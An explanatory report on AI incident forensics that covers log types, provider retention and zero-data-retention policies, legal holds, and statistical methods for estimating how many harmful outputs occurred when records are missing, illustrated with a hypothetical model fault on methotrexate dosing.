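# Deleted logs, zero-retention customers and legal holds in AI incident investigations

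## What records does an AI incident leave, and what can each one show?

An AI incident investigation tries to establish what an AI system did, to whom and why, after it has caused harm or nearly done so. The investigator may be the company that runs the model, a business that uses it, a regulator, a doctor or a court. All of them depend on records of what people typed, what the system answered, and details such as the time of a request. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises the field around access to such evidence, because investigators can conclude only what the evidence they can reach supports. Many of these records are kept for only a few weeks, and some are never created.

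Suppose that on 2 March a company releases a new version of its model that sometimes answers "once a day" when asked how often to take methotrexate. People with rheumatoid arthritis take this drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The company is the provider, meaning that it runs the model. Some people ask about the dose through the provider's own chat app, and others through an assistant that a pharmacy chain has built on the model or a tool that a hospital group has set up for its staff. The chain and the hospital group are customers, meaning businesses or developers that build on the model or buy access to it. On 10 April a doctor reports a poisoned patient who says the pharmacy assistant recommended a daily dose. The provider withdraws the version on 13 April, six weeks after release.

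Those six weeks are one incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or could have, and which someone then investigates. Definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. Those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near misses. The wider definition suits a discussion of records because a person who read the wrong dose and ignored it will probably never complain, so only the logs could record that case. According to the paper, it is also unsettled whether a fault that recurs for many people is one incident or many. Here it is simplest to treat it as one incident containing many wrong answers.

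### Five questions

An investigator of the methotrexate fault wants to know five things:

- Did it happen? (Did the assistant really tell this patient to take the drug daily?)
- How many requests were open to the fault?
- How many of those requests went wrong?
- Whom did the wrong answers affect?
- What caused them?

Without the text of a conversation, it may be impossible to establish whether an AI incident happened at all. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors described a man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about his diet. They had no access to the conversation, and The Jerusalem Post quotes them as saying that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what the output was. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported that they could use the dates to narrow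 the model down only to version 3.5 or 4.0. Putting similar questions to the model afterwards can show what it might have told him, but any account of what it did tell him rests on his memory.

### The records, and who holds them

Content is the prompts that go into a model and the outputs that come out, including text, images and files. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses the word "transcript" for the sequence of prompts and outputs, along with the model's calls to outside tools. Content is the direct evidence of whether the bad advice happened and how many answers went wrong. An investigator needs both the prompt and the output. A prompt alone shows only that somebody asked about a dose. An output reading "take it once a day" is correct for many drugs, so an investigator can't judge it without knowing which drug the prompt was about.

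The input also contains more than the user typed. The pharmacy chain's software adds standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and perhaps a page from a drug leaflet it has looked up. Only the full input, called the context window, shows what the model was working from, and a patient's screenshot leaves most of it out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers of AI evidence by how fast they decay, from fastest to slowest. The context window is near the top, below the working memory of the chips that run the model, because it usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it. Logs are further down the ranking. They are easy enough to copy when they exist, but the difficulty is often whether they exist at all.

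Metadata means facts about a request other than its content, such as time, account, model version and length. Both the provider and the customer may hold it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for the logs that businesses keep of their own calls to AI models, shows what metadata can include: the model requested, the model that answered, identifiers for the response and the conversation, the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random an answer is. A customer may request a model by its general name and get whichever version the provider is running at the time, so investigators need the name of the model that answered to tie a request to the fault. The standard recommends that field but doesn't require it, so some customers' logs will lack it.

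If only metadata survives, the provider can still count the requests that the faulty version handled between 2 March and 13 April. If there were 30 million, that figure establishes exposure, meaning the number of requests that reached the faulty version. It is only an upper limit on the number that concerned methotrexate, because most did not and metadata can't be used to identify those that did. The provider also can't count the wrong answers, because a correct reply of "once a week" and a dangerous one of "once a day" have the same number of words and can come from the same version in the same minute, leaving metadata that looks alike.

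Metadata can partly show who was affected, because it identifies accounts and the provider can write to them. But for requests that came through the pharmacy chain, the provider may see only the chain's account and not the patients' names, which only the chain knows. The account holder may also not be the patient, as when a daughter asks on her father's behalf. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template in which the reporter enters harmed users and non-users separately and marks each figure as known, estimated or unknown.

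Classifier results are the scores or labels, such as "self-harm" or "weapons", that automated filters attach to a request or an answer. Providers produce most of them, and customers who run their own filters hold some too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes them in its developer documentation as metadata derived from content. They can remain after the text is deleted and still give some indication of its subject. If the provider in the example had a label for medical questions, it could narrow the 30 million down to a much smaller group. It probably could not find the wrong answers, though, because these filters look for content that is plainly harmful or breaks the usage rules, and they may well not flag a polite but mistaken reply about an arthritis drug. Once the text is gone, nobody can check an old label or run a better filter.

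Application state is content that the provider stores because a product feature needs it, such as a saved conversation in the chat app or a file that a user uploaded. The user or customer can often delete it. It is some of the best evidence for one person's case because it preserves the exchange in order and links it to an account. It provides much less evidence about people who used the model through products that save nothing.

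An abuse-monitoring log is a provider's temporary store of content and classifier results, kept to detect breaches of its usage rules. The pharmacy chain's traffic may appear there even if the chain uses no feature that saves conversations. The log is the provider's most valuable record for counting wrong answers because it can cover many customers at once. But the provider designed it to catch misuse and deletes it on a schedule that suits that purpose.

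The customer's own logs can fill some of the gaps. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider having logs but not the model the most common position in practice, and the one from which people most often first detect an incident. The pharmacy chain, which is in this position, can record which patient was signed in, which leaflet its software retrieved and what finally appeared on the screen, but it may not have kept all of this. OpenTelemetry advises that logging software should leave out instructions, prompts and outputs by default, because they are sensitive and bulky, and should let developers switch them on. A chain that accepted the default would have a record of when its assistant answered but not of what it said. The standard also offers the option of storing the text separately under tighter access, with only a pointer to it in the log.

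Users also hold copies, such as screenshots, exported chat histories, and traces on their devices that they may not know about. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) ran simulated criminal prompts on a single Windows 11 computer and then removed the application. The text of an email that ChatGPT had written was still in the computer's working memory, provided that nobody had restarted it. They got prompts and timestamps far more easily from the account's export. The result shows that recovery from a device is possible, but investigators can't assume it will work elsewhere, because the study did not test a computer with an encrypted drive.

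A user's copy of a conversation can show that one person received the bad advice. It is stronger evidence if it includes the conversation's identifier, because the provider can then find the matching entry in its logs (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). When people run a model on their own computers, there is no provider log, and the device may be the only place to look. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) recommends that the makers of Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models this way, add an optional log of prompts and responses with reliable timestamps and protection against tampering.

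Investigating the cause of an incident takes nearly all of these records, and some that aren't tied to any single request. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into faults in how developers built the system, circumstances of the particular use, and errors in how the system handled the task. In their scheme, user prompts help identify circumstances, change logs (the provider's notes on what it changed between versions) help identify development faults, and outputs and metadata help with all three. In the methotrexate case, a cluster of complaints starting on 2 March would point to the new version, and the change log might then show that the provider had added a batch of badly labelled medical text to the training data.

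To test that idea, the provider would rerun the old prompts through the faulty version, but the answers may differ. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what a replay can depend on, including the model version, the settings, the random seed and the state of any documents the software looked up. An outsider may also find that the provider has since changed or retired that version. The provider, rather than the person who was hurt, also tends to hold the records that best explain a cause, such as model weights and training data.

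### Three ways for content to be missing

Content may have passed its retention window, the time between a record's creation and its scheduled deletion. If the provider kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, then on 10 April, when the doctor's report came in, the logs would reach back to 11 March. Logs from the first nine days of the fault would already be gone, and investigators would lose another day of logs with each further day of delay. Expired content sometimes survives in a saved chat or a customer's log.

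It may also never have been stored. The hospital group in the example has zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store the group's content after answering a request, with stated exceptions. The provider would have had no text from the hospital group to examine, however quickly the doctor had reported the poisoning. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may not be possible in such cases. Investigators would then have to rely mainly on whatever the group itself had logged.

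Sometimes the content exists but the investigator is not allowed to read it. A regulator may lack the power to demand it, or a contract may bar the provider's own staff from looking. OpenAI describes one arrangement in which it keeps customer content in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. This is the only kind of missing content that a change in permission can bring back. In a US lawsuit, the usual way to get access is discovery, the stage at which each side must hand relevant evidence to the other.

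An investigator's observable share is the fraction of the traffic exposed to a fault whose content still exists and which that investigator can examine. If the provider's staff could read the text of 12 million of the 30 million requests, their observable share would be 40%, while a regulator on the same incident might have a share of zero.

### What a legal hold can save

A legal hold suspends the normal deletion of records that a legal case or an official inquiry may need. An organisation can impose one on itself as soon as it has good reason to expect a dispute. A preservation order has a similar effect, but it is a command from a court or authority to keep specified records. *Log Preservation*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes the underlying practice as keeping logs that an organisation would normally discard.

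A legal hold can only preserve what an organisation still has. With a 30-day window, a hold on 10 April would save the abuse-monitoring logs from 11 March onwards, but not those from the previous nine days. A hold on 27 March would have saved everything back to the release, but nobody had noticed a problem by then. For the hospital group, a hold on either date would recover no past traffic, because under ZDR the provider has no stored text to preserve. The provider would have to start storing the group's content, and could capture only future requests.

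## How long do AI companies keep prompts and outputs, and who is exempt?

As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete prompts and outputs within 30 days if they were sent through an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to communicate with a model. They usually keep chats in consumer apps much longer, until the user deletes them. Some business customers are exempt from standard retention through zero data retention (ZDR) or a similar setting.

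The table gives the normal retention rules for five companies. For Microsoft and Amazon, it covers the cloud platforms where businesses run AI models, including models made by other companies. Many of the companies' documents are undated, and "late 2026" marks those that mention models or events from that period.

| Provider and product | How long the provider normally keeps content | Date of the rule |
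|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Undated |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, business | As the administrator sets, with a 90-day minimum; deleted chats up to 30 days | Undated |
| OpenAI: standard API | Up to 30 days in the abuse-monitoring log; some features longer | Undated (late 2026) |
| OpenAI: API with ZDR | None, apart from suspected child abuse images and features that need storage | Undated (late 2026) |
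| Anthropic: Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training | Five-year rule from 2025; the rest undated |
| Anthropic: Claude, business | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | Undated |
| Anthropic: standard API | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Undated |
| Anthropic: API with ZDR | None, apart from flagged content (up to 2 years) and features that need storage | Undated (late 2026) |
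| Google: Gemini app, consumer | 18 months unless the user changes it; temporary chats 72 hours; human-reviewed chats up to 3 years | October 2026 |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | Undated |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | No abuse log unless a filter flags the activity, then prompts for up to 90 days | Undated (late 2026) |
| Microsoft: Foundry | A sample of content after signs of abuse; the policy gives no number of days | October 2025 |
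| Microsoft: Foundry with modified monitoring | None for abuse monitoring | October 2025 |
| Amazon: Bedrock | Depends on the model; flagged content up to 30 days for most OpenAI models | Undated (late 2026) |
| Amazon: Bedrock set to "none" | None | Undated (late 2026) |

### When a deleted chat disappears

When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from their view immediately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, and support staff cannot restore it. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons and chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. If ChatGPT has saved an uploaded file to the user's library, the file stays there until the user deletes it separately.

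Because the 30 days are a maximum, it is hard to know what a legal hold would save. Suppose a patient in the methotrexate example asked the provider's own chat app about the dose on 9 March and deleted the chat on 20 March. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the provider could erase the text at any time up to 19 April, so a hold on 10 April, when the doctor's report arrived, might be too late. If the patient had used a temporary chat, which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days, the last copy would normally have been erased by 8 April, two days before the report.

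Google's limit for temporary chats is much shorter, at 72 hours, according to the questions and answers published with its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and updated on 26 October 2026. The same limit applies when a user switches off the setting that saves activity. Google keeps ordinary chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. If human reviewers have looked at a chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat. Google separates chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, so a surviving copy may show what the model said but not which patient read it.

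Copies of Claude chats can also outlast deletion. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day deletion limit as OpenAI, but if users let the company train on their chats, it can keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Anthropic introduced the five-year period in 2025 and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training. The period applies only to chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing it. Anthropic also keeps data tied to feedback, such as a click on the thumbs-down button, for five years. A patient who clicked thumbs-down on an answer with the wrong dose could therefore leave a record that lasts much longer than if they had given no feedback.

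Employers have more control over retention in business versions of these apps. OpenAI's listing in the app directory of Slack, a workplace messaging service, gives a minimum retention period of 90 days for a workspace and lets its administrators set anything longer. Business users of Claude can delete their own chats, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* again allows up to 30 days for the chats to be removed from the company's systems. Anthropic also offers organisations an interface for compliance checks, which provides transcripts that include sessions run on employees' own machines. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives the retention period for those transcripts as six years, unless the organisation has set its own limit.

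### OpenAI's 30-day log and the two ways out of it

For most uses of its API, OpenAI keeps an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days. It can keep the log longer if the law requires, or if it reasonably needs the records to protect its services or other people from harm. OpenAI keeps no such log for speech transcription, even for ordinary customers.

Customers can apply for one of two options that keep their content out of the log. Modified Abuse Monitoring does this without changing any product features. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) does it too, but also turns off optional storage when a customer requests text.

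OpenAI's Responses API, one of its interfaces for generating text, stores each response by default for at least 30 days as application state, so that the customer's software can retrieve it later. If the pharmacy chain had no special arrangement, the wrong answer about methotrexate could exist both as application state and in the abuse log. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, it would exist only as application state. Under ZDR, it would exist in neither place, even if the chain's software had asked OpenAI to store it.

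OpenAI has to approve either option before a customer can apply it to a whole organisation or to individual projects. The pharmacy chain might have ZDR for software that reads prescriptions and ordinary logging for its public assistant, so an investigator needs to know which project sent the request.

Customers that want OpenAI to store their data in certain places, such as Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom, must use Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. For Europe, OpenAI also accepts two arrangements under which it may keep some content. The log is therefore likely to contain less text from customers who store their data outside the United States, so an investigator can't treat the remaining text as a random sample.

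### Features that store content even under ZDR

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls ZDR a "clear promise", but whether it holds for a given request depends on the endpoint, the address within the API that handles a particular function. Some endpoints have to store data to work, such as those that let software return to a conversation a week later or accept files for later use.

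OpenAI lists some endpoints as ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR), and these may store content even when a ZDR organisation uses them. Saved conversations and batch jobs (large sets of requests that run in the background) stay until the customer deletes them. Files do too, unless they have an expiry date. For its older Assistants feature, OpenAI removes material 30 days after the customer deletes it and otherwise keeps it indefinitely.

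This could change what investigators find in the methotrexate example. The hospital group's ZDR contract would normally leave the provider with no text. But if the group's developers had built the staff tool on saved conversations, the wrong answers could still be on the provider's systems, and a legal hold could preserve them. Someone would have to check which endpoints the tool used, because this would not be clear from the contract alone.

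Anthropic has similar exceptions. It keeps batch jobs for 29 days, files until they expire or the customer deletes them, and data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days. ZDR customers can generally still use these features, but Anthropic treats them as having opted out of ZDR for that data. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is stricter. According to AWS's *Data retention*, its AI model platform, Bedrock, rejects requests to store a response through the Responses API if the account is set to keep nothing.

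A developer who turns off storage for a single request on Bedrock, without setting the account to "none", may mistakenly assume that no copy exists. AWS warns that some models still retain the data for safety review, and the customer can't retrieve that copy. A developer who can't find a response therefore can't conclude that AWS has deleted it.

Companies also define zero data retention (ZDR) differently. For one specialised Gemini model, Google keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. It says these logs still meet ZDR standards for customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, because its staff have no right to read them. An investigator told only that a customer has ZDR might wrongly conclude that no logs exist.

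Caches, which hold data briefly to speed up repeated requests, are a smaller exception. OpenAI may keep encrypted numerical data computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. This data is unlikely to help anyone investigating a complaint that arrives weeks later.

### What providers keep despite ZDR

ZDR does not cover suspected images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans images and files as customers submit them and keeps suspect images for manual review, whatever arrangement the customer has. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows the company to store and review suspect inputs or outputs and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Legal requirements can also override ZDR at OpenAI and Anthropic.

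Anthropic has a much broader exception for content that its automated safety systems flag. It may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, even from a ZDR customer. Under its standard rules for business products, it may also keep the classifier scores of flagged chats for up to seven years. It still retains safety classifier results for ZDR customers. OpenAI's standing exception to ZDR covers only images and files, although OpenAI reserves the right to retain flagged content from particular customers after written notice.

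Two years is long enough for many investigations of deliberate misuse, such as repeated requests for help with a cyberattack. It is much less useful for investigating the methotrexate fault, because filters would probably miss it. Keeping the scores for another five years adds little once the text they were based on has been deleted.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of data retention for the company's most capable models, so they are generally unavailable under its ordinary zero-data-retention terms.

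Anthropic's documents do not quite agree on whether it retains inputs and outputs from its other models without ZDR. It tells API customers that it deletes them within 30 days, which implies that it may keep them until then. But it tells developers that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for those most capable models. It is safest to treat 30 days as an upper limit, so customers should plan for the text to be kept that long, and investigators should plan for it to be deleted sooner.

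### Different defaults on the big cloud platforms

Google sells access to its Gemini models in two main ways, with very different defaults. On the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts, any added context and outputs for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. If the provider in the methotrexate example had done the same, its log on 10 April would have gone back to 14 February, well before the fault began, and would still have held every record from the six weeks.

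For most Gemini models on Google Cloud, Google keeps an abuse log only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity. It may then log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. The rule mentions only prompts, so an investigator might find a patient's question but not the answer that put the patient at risk. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, rather than Google's standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default, without applying for zero data retention (ZDR).

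Developers who use the Gemini API can also have their own copy. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer and cover everything from the user's request to the model's response. For projects created since 26 October 2026, Google turns them on by default for its main text-generation calls, whereas OpenTelemetry advises leaving text out unless a developer asks for it. The logs last up to 55 days by default, but a developer can cut that to as little as seven or copy chosen entries into a dataset with no time limit. If Google's abuse log has expired, an investigator should still ask the developer for these logs.

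ZDR on the Gemini API may remove identifiable metadata, such as IP addresses and account IDs, as well as text. Users in the Google developer forum thread *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API* quote a Google rule that ZDR clears this metadata before logging. That would make it harder to find the people who received a bad answer.

On its Foundry platform, Microsoft looks for signs of abuse and may then select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models do most of the review without storing the text, and a separate store holds content that human reviewers may need to see. Microsoft's policy, last revised on 3 October 2025, gives no retention period for this store. When Lesson (2026), in *How can I get a zero data retention agreement*, asked about this on Microsoft's help forum, a moderator replied that the service keeps prompts and outputs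 for up to 30 days. The reply reads as if this applies to all traffic, but the policy, which is better evidence of what Microsoft stores, describes only a sample.

Microsoft can approve a customer for modified abuse monitoring, which ends the storage and human review of that customer's prompts and outputs. The customer can confirm this by checking that the "ContentLogging" property on its account is "false". Investigators could ask for the same check, but it shows only the current setting, not what Microsoft stored before the change.

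Amazon gives customers more control over retention. If a Bedrock account's retention is set to "none", AWS keeps none of its content in durable storage and blocks its requests to any model that requires retention. Under the default setting, AWS keeps only classifier-flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, for up to 30 days.

### Who has the copy when a request goes through another company?

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant runs on an OpenAI model that the chain buys through Google Cloud. On 20 March a patient asks about methotrexate, and the assistant gives the dangerous daily dose.

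The question goes first to the chain's own server, which may log the text, and then to Google Cloud. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google by default logs the prompt, any files and the response in its own storage in the United States for up to 30 days, so the text could survive there until 19 April. An investigator who asked OpenAI to search the logs of its own API would not find the text there.

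The chain itself might wrongly believe that no provider had its patients' questions. If it already had ZDR for OpenAI's direct API, that approval would not carry over to Google Cloud. It would need to make a new request through Google, which passes it to OpenAI for a decision. Google would store the questions until OpenAI approved the request and Google applied the setting. After that, Google would stop writing the text to disk but would still record details such as token counts and response times.

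If the chain had bought the model from Amazon or Microsoft, there might be no provider copy of the same wrong answer. On Bedrock, the abuse-detection system would keep the answer only if a classifier had flagged it, though the Responses API might store it as application state. On Foundry, Microsoft would store it for abuse review only if it was part of a suspicious sample. Neither company shares such content with OpenAI, so the observable share for a fault in an OpenAI model depends partly on which company sold access to it.

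Product names can make it hard to tell which company handles the data. Anthropic's models are available through both "Claude Platform on AWS", where Anthropic processes the data, and "Amazon Bedrock", where Amazon does. Google Cloud also has one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. The companies' documents conflict about Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, so an investigator would have to ask both companies. Google says that customers must share prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

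A gateway, which passes requests to model providers, adds another company that handles prompts and outputs. Vercel runs one that works with many providers. Its *AI Gateway Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, updated on 22 September 2026, says that the gateway deletes prompts and responses as soon as a request is complete but keeps metadata, including the model, the provider, the number of tokens and the duration. An investigator can use this metadata to learn which provider answered and might still have the text.

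By default, Vercel's gateway does not consider retention policies when it chooses a provider. If a customer turns on zero data retention (ZDR), the gateway uses only providers that have committed to it, but Vercel calls these commitments "self-reported". Even with ZDR on, a web search tool run by the provider may send part of the prompt to a separate service, which may keep it under its own rules. OpenRouter, another gateway, also excludes plugins and tools such as web search from its ZDR setting.

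### How much traffic is under ZDR?

None of these companies' retention documents gives the share of traffic under ZDR. Providers could probably calculate it, since they need to know which accounts have ZDR and typically keep request counts for billing. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether ZDR covers 2% or 40% of a model's traffic. The share for a particular incident could also be far from the average, because a fault in a hospital tool would affect a very different mix of customers from a fault in a consumer app.

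## How well can a harmful behaviour be counted when part of the traffic is gone?

When part of the traffic is gone, investigators can usually estimate a minimum number of harmful outputs, but the maximum depends mostly on what they assume about the requests they cannot read.

This hypothetical example uses rounder numbers than the methotrexate case. A provider releases a version of its model that sometimes gives dangerous drug doses. It discovers the fault and withdraws the version on day 45. By then the version has answered 30 million requests, spread evenly over that time. ZDR customers sent 40% of them. The provider logs the content of all the other requests and deletes it after 30 days.

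On day 45, the logs cover the last 30 of the 45 days, or two-thirds of the period. They cover only the 60% of traffic that came from customers without ZDR. The observable share is therefore:

0.6 × 30/45 = 0.40, or 40%

Reviewers can read 12 million requests. Of the 18 million they cannot read, 12 million came from zero-retention customers and 6 million have passed their retention window.

Now suppose the provider takes five days to impose a legal hold, and deletion continues in the meantime. The faulty version is no longer running, so no new records replace the ones that expire. On day 50 the logs cover only 25 days of the fault:

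0.6 × 25/45 = 0.33, or 33%

Each day of delay costs 400,000 readable requests, and by day 75 none would be left.

This calculation assumes that traffic was even over the 45 days. If use of the new version grew during that time, more of the requests would fall in the last 30 days and the share would be above 40%. If users had deleted some of their own chats, the share might be lower. A provider with complete metadata can account for growth by using actual daily counts.

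### Counting in the part that survives

The provider's reviewers draw 10,000 requests at random from the 12 million and judge 12 of the answers harmful. That rate of 0.12% suggests about 14,400 harmful answers in the readable traffic. The draw has to be random, because if the reviewers had started from conversations that a filter had flagged or a user had complained about, they could learn very little about the rate from 12 cases.

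When harm is this rare, small errors in classifying answers can greatly distort the count. An automated classifier that wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless answers would raise about 10 false alarms in 10,000 answers, nearly as many as the 12 cases. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot conversations, warns that a classifier's calibration may not carry over to live traffic. It suggests testing classifiers on synthetic or outside data so that staff need not routinely read users' conversations. That is reasonable for everyday monitoring, but after an incident somebody should read the flagged answers, and some of the unflagged ones, to check the classifier's results.

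The 14,400 is also a count of answers, and the number of people harmed could be very different. One patient may have asked three times, and another may have read the wrong dose and ignored it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend estimating exposure separately from harm, because otherwise a product can look more dangerous when it is only being used more.

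### Why the unseen traffic may be different

Applying the 0.12% rate to all 30 million requests gives 36,000 harmful answers, but this estimate is sound only if the rate was the same in the 18 million requests that nobody can read. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", meaning that whether a record is missing has nothing to do with what it would have shown. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption is rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation, and logs are data of that kind.

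Zero-retention customers asked for the arrangement, often because they handle sensitive material, so they are not a random sample of customers, and hospitals and banks are probably over-represented. Their system prompts may differ too. A hospital might tell the model to quote doses only from an approved list, which could prevent the fault entirely, while another customer might ask for short answers without warnings. Some customers run the model as an agent that carries out a task in many steps using outside tools, and a wrong dose in an early step could spread to several later outputs.

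These differences could raise or lower the total. If the rate among ZDR customers were 1.2%, ten times the sample's rate, and the expired traffic resembled the sample, the overall rate would be 0.552%, or 165,600 harmful answers. If the ZDR customers' instructions had prevented every wrong dose, the overall rate would be 0.072%, or 21,600. The reviewers' 10,000 requests would be the same in both cases.

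Users can also distort the count by deleting conversations, and the ones they delete may be the worst. Whether deleted chats differ from kept ones was a point of dispute in the New York Times case against OpenAI. Suppose users delete half of the chats that contain a harmful answer, out of distress or embarrassment, and 5% of the rest. The rate among the surviving chats would be only a little over half the true rate. But a user who plans to complain has a reason to keep the chat, and some providers keep flagged content for much longer than ordinary content, so a sample taken after the ordinary logs have expired could overstate the rate.

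Large published samples have similar gaps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. OpenAI's public statistics on ChatGPT use cover only accounts generally managed by individuals. According to OpenAI's notes on the underlying data, the sample also excludes users who opted out of training or say they are under 18. An investigator therefore can't assume that rates from any of these samples apply to a hospital's ZDR tool.

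The readable requests are a safer guide to the 6 million expired ones, because both came from the same kinds of customers. But the first 15 days of the fault may have differed from the last 30. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. They caution that changes to system prompts during the period complicate the comparison.

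### What metadata can repair

If metadata survives for all 30 million requests, investigators can correct for the differences it records. Suppose that 8,000 of the sampled requests were short chats, with 4 harmful answers, and 2,000 came from long sessions, with 8. The rates are 0.05% and 0.4%. Token counts show that long sessions made up a fifth of the readable traffic but half of the unseen traffic. Giving each group its proper weight puts the unseen rate at 0.225%:

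0.5 × 0.05% + 0.5 × 0.4% = 0.225%

The overall rate rises from 0.12% to 0.183%, and the estimated total from 36,000 to 54,900. This improves on simple extrapolation, which ignored information the provider had.

Reweighting still works only if long sessions go wrong as often under ZDR as without it. Metadata can show that two sessions had the same length and used the same model version, but not that one customer's system prompt included a list of safe doses. Horowitz and Manski (1995) make the general point that when some people do not respond to a survey, a single estimate for the whole population requires untestable assumptions about the missing answers, except in special cases.

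Some groups may have no readable members. If every hospital is under ZDR, the sample contains no hospital requests to reweight. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. The estimate for long sessions rests on 8 cases, so the true rate in readable long sessions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17% to 0.79%. Reweighting magnifies that uncertainty by applying the rate to 9 million unseen requests.

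### Bounds that assume nothing about the unseen part

An alternative is to calculate the overall rate in the best and worst possible cases. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) derives such bounds and applies them to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and wanted to know how many had a home six months later. They could find only 64 of the men, and 21 of those had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share was 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them did, it was 63 out of 106, or 59%. The true share for the group had to lie between these two figures, whatever the reason the men were missing.

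The same reasoning works for the faulty model. Let *s* be the observable share, *r* the rate of harmful answers in the readable traffic and *u* the unknown rate in the rest. Then:

overall rate = s·r + (1 − s)·u

Nobody knows *u*, but it cannot be below 0 or above 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lower bound, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound:

- lower bound: s·r = 0.4 × 0.12% = 0.048%
- upper bound: s·r + (1 − s) = 0.048% + 60% = 60.048%

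The gap between the two bounds always equals the unseen share, here 60 percentage points. With the five-day delay and the same rate in the sample, the bounds would be 0.04% and 66.7%. The minimum number of harmful answers would fall from 14,400 to 12,000, even though the fault had done the same damage.

A bigger sample does not remove the uncertainty caused by the missing requests. If the reviewers read all 12 million requests, they would know *r* exactly but nothing about the other 18 million. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this branch of statistics, notes that such problems improve only with better data, such as data with fewer missing records. Here, that could mean logs from some of the ZDR customers or a small random sample that the provider had kept for longer.

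Many researchers find bounds like these too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped to propose a related worst-case method for surveys in 1954 and later played it down because the results were too large to be useful. An upper bound of 60% looks absurd for this fault, since far fewer than 60% of requests are about drug doses. The lower bound is much more useful because it supports a claim of at least roughly 14,400 harmful answers, subject to sampling error, whatever the ZDR customers' traffic contained.

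### Narrowing the range with an assumption

Investigators can often rule out the worst case with a fact about the fault. This fault can occur only when an answer concerns medicines. If classifier labels survived for the unseen requests and showed that at most 3% of them concerned medicines, *u* could be no higher than 3%, and the upper bound would fall from 60.048% to 1.848%. This requires accurate labels, but investigators can check their accuracy on the readable traffic, where they have both the labels and the text.

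Without such a fact, they can assume that the unseen rate is at most *k* times the seen one. The upper bound is then:

s·r + (1 − s)·k·r

With *k* = 5, the upper bound is 0.048% + 0.6 × 5 × 0.12% = 0.408%. The lower bound stays at 0.048% because the unseen traffic might contain no harmful answers.

The sample doesn't show that 5 is the right number. A study by Williams and colleagues offers a rough guide. It used older conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with live traffic. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When the forecasts used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat test is the closer parallel, since it uses one group's conversations to predict behaviour in another's.

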